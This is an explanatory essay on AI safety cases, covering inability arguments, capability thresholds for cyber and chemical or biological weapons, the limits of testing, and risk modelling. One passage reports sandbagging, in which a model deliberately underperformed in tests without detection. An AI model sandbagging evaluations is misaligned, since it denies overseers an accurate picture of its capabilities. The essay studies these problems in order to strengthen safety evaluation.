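Goemans and colleagues worked out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks. For familiar types of attack, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise might use the AI system to find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software. The developer then gives the AI system hacking puzzles that require finding a string of characters hidden in a computer, and compares its scores with those of people of different skill levels. The argument succeeds if the AI system can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

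To keep the list manageable, the developer can test only the easiest harmful scenarios, assuming that a system that can't carry those out can't carry out harder ones.

Tests can't cover types of attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to notice new attacks after release and respond in time. This part of their case is a forecast about the developer, not an inability argument. They acknowledge that the harm might come too quickly, or that the developer might be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

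### How an inability argument can fail

A toddler who fails to open the pool gate in a test may climb the fence instead. He may have failed only because he was tired that day, and he may be able to open the gate once he grows.

A system that fails a capability test may still be dangerous if that capability turns out not to be necessary for causing harm. *Safety Cases* suggests testing whether a system can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, as a sign of whether it could support itself on the internet. But a system that can't open an account could use one that somebody else had opened. Test designers may also test for the wrong skills because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

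Goemans and colleagues also point out that their template covers whether AI makes attackers more skilled, but not whether it lets them attack more often or on a larger scale. A fraudster who can send a million convincing emails instead of a hundred is more dangerous, even if the emails are no better than before.

The tests may also miss a capability that the system has. One success is enough to show that a system can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Good testers therefore try many prompts, give the system tools, and train it on examples of people doing the task. Even this can fail if the system would do the task by a method that differs from the examples.

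Some invented numbers show how much the quality of the tests matters. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a system has a dangerous capability, and that tests would reveal such a capability 80% of the time if the system had it. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the system has the capability is still about 8%. If the tests would reveal it only 40% of the time, the remaining chance is about 20%.

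A system might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in tests without being caught, although OpenAI had told it to evade detection.

Finally, a system can gain a capability after the tests, when users find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools or train it further. Developers can allow for this by showing a margin of safety, meaning that the system fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. GPT-2, an early language model, would have had an enormous margin. But *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as weak for more advanced systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.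 A developer that keeps making its systems more useful should therefore expect that it will eventually be unable to use this argument.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts trained refusals among the internal limits that can support a claim of inability. This seems to be a mistake, because a trained refusal is closer to unwillingness than to inability. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may know exactly how, and a clever request or further training might get it to answer.

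The people who write a safety case may not notice what they have left out. Charles Haddon-Cave raised this kind of concern in 2009 after investigating the crash of a British military aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. *Safety Cases* recommends using both, with outside experts writing the risk case. A how-possibly explanation is very useful here, because the experts can object to a safety case by describing one credible path to catastrophe that it doesn't block, without having to predict that events will follow that path.

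### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers set capability thresholds in advance and plan stronger precautions for models that reach them. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if either of these is true:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
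- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which it hadn't yet released. OpenAI based this on preliminary results from the previous few days and on expert assessments, and gave no scores. "Cannot rule out" expresses an epistemic possibility. OpenAI was saying that it lacked a good enough argument that Astra couldn't do these things, not that Astra could. That was enough for it to tighten security and pause any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements.

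On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model had reached the Critical level, which required evidence of success. Astra had scored 100% on a test of developing exploits from known flaws. Since it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

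These results, which are OpenAI's own, would refute the claim that Astra couldn't do such things. They don't quite establish everything in the definition, which refers to "many" systems and "all severity levels", so OpenAI had to generalise from a few successes. That is reasonable when deciding whether to take precautions, but it would be less reasonable to conclude from a few failures that a model was harmless.

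The choice of standard matters most in doubtful cases. Suppose tests leave a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold. A developer that takes precautions unless it can rule this out will take them, while one that waits for proof that the model is above the threshold won't. But ruling it out can't require certainty, or every model would need the strictest precautions. OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement how small the chance would have to be to count as ruled out.

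The threshold concerns only what Astra can do, so neither announcement implies that it will cause a catastrophe. But after 1 September, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked the capability. When OpenAI released the model two days later, its argument had to depend on how the model would behave and how well the safeguards would work.

### Two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that even a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

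Anthropic can treat a model as having reached CB-1 without showing that anyone could make a weapon with its help. It has applied precautions without such proof before, describing the protections for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic bases its judgments about these weapons on automated tests and, for its most advanced models, on tests with human experts and other participants.

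The judgment that a model is below CB-2 is an inability claim, so it depends on what the model fails to do. The evidence is clearest for Claude Mythos 5.1, another model that Anthropic places between the two thresholds. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic relied mostly on tests in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to give them good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice.

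The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold, but they found the evidence thin. The tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, the reviewers estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. Anthropic also hadn't disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

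Independent checks may be rare across the field. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim, but this was a small pilot study and he was the only rater.

The line between the thresholds has also become harder to draw. *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of an Anthropic system card, describes the verdict that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic uses broader safeguards than it did for the earlier Opus 5, including limits on some biology research that could do good as well as harm. It therefore takes some extra precautions before it judges that a model has crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes formalizing this practice by adding warning levels that partial evidence would trigger. If developers fixed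 these levels in advance, they would have less room to explain away inconvenient results.

Anthropic judged a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to be below the CB-2 threshold partly because it estimated that Haiku's abilities in this area were well below those of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which were also below the threshold. This comparison avoids a lot of testing, but it works only if the weaker model is weaker at everything that matters. Haiku did better than Mythos 5.1 in one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. And if Anthropic had misjudged the stronger models, the comparison could lead it to misjudge Haiku too.

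### What official texts ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to describe how those models could cause harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* quotes the code's definition of risk modelling, which refers to "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The systemic risks listed in the code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

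Since the definition uses the word "might", a developer can't leave out a pathway merely because nobody has shown that events will follow it. But the code also asks for an estimate of the risk, so describing the pathway isn't enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts disagree on what the state of the art is.

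According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, loss of control depends on a system's capabilities, its propensity to do harm, and its opportunity to do so. If all three are necessary, a developer could argue that a system is safe by showing that one of them is absent.

Capability, propensity and opportunity aren't equally easy to rule out. To check for a harmful capability, testers can at least give a system a task and see whether it succeeds. Ruling out a harmful propensity is harder because testers can't safely create the situations that matter most. A system's opportunities to cause harm can also change whenever a customer connects it to something new.

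### Why scenarios are hard to compare

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains why it is difficult for a regulator to settle these questions by quantifying the risk of each scenario and checking whether the total is low enough.

Different teams may represent the same scenario differently, for example as a fault tree or as a network of interdependent probabilities, which makes their results hard to compare. The number of pairs of quantities that might be related also grows quickly, from ten in a model with five uncertain quantities to 45 in a model with ten. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

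Good inputs for risk estimates are also hard to get. Tests are better at showing whether a system has a capability than how likely anyone is to use it for harm. To estimate how much AI adds to the danger, researchers also need to know what attackers could do without it, which will become harder to determine as more attackers use AI. Few experts understand both AI and the particular danger well enough to fill these gaps.

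A more serious problem for claims of safety is that nobody can list every scenario. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% chance of some disaster, and the scenarios in a model have a combined chance of 2%. If those estimates are right, the system is too dangerous, whatever the modellers left out. But if the scenarios have a combined chance of 0.5%, the missing ones might add another 1%, so the regulator can't call the system safe without an upper bound of at most 1% on the total risk.

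Researchers also cannot check these models against past events, as insurers do with models of flood risk, because there is no record of AI catastrophes and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can still test whether small changes to a model's assumptions greatly change its conclusions, but a model that passes this test may still be wrong.

The workshop report suggests building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Even if two models give very different estimates of the expected damage, both might show that one precaution would reduce it more than another. That would help a developer decide which precaution to take first, but not whether the system would then be safe enough to release.
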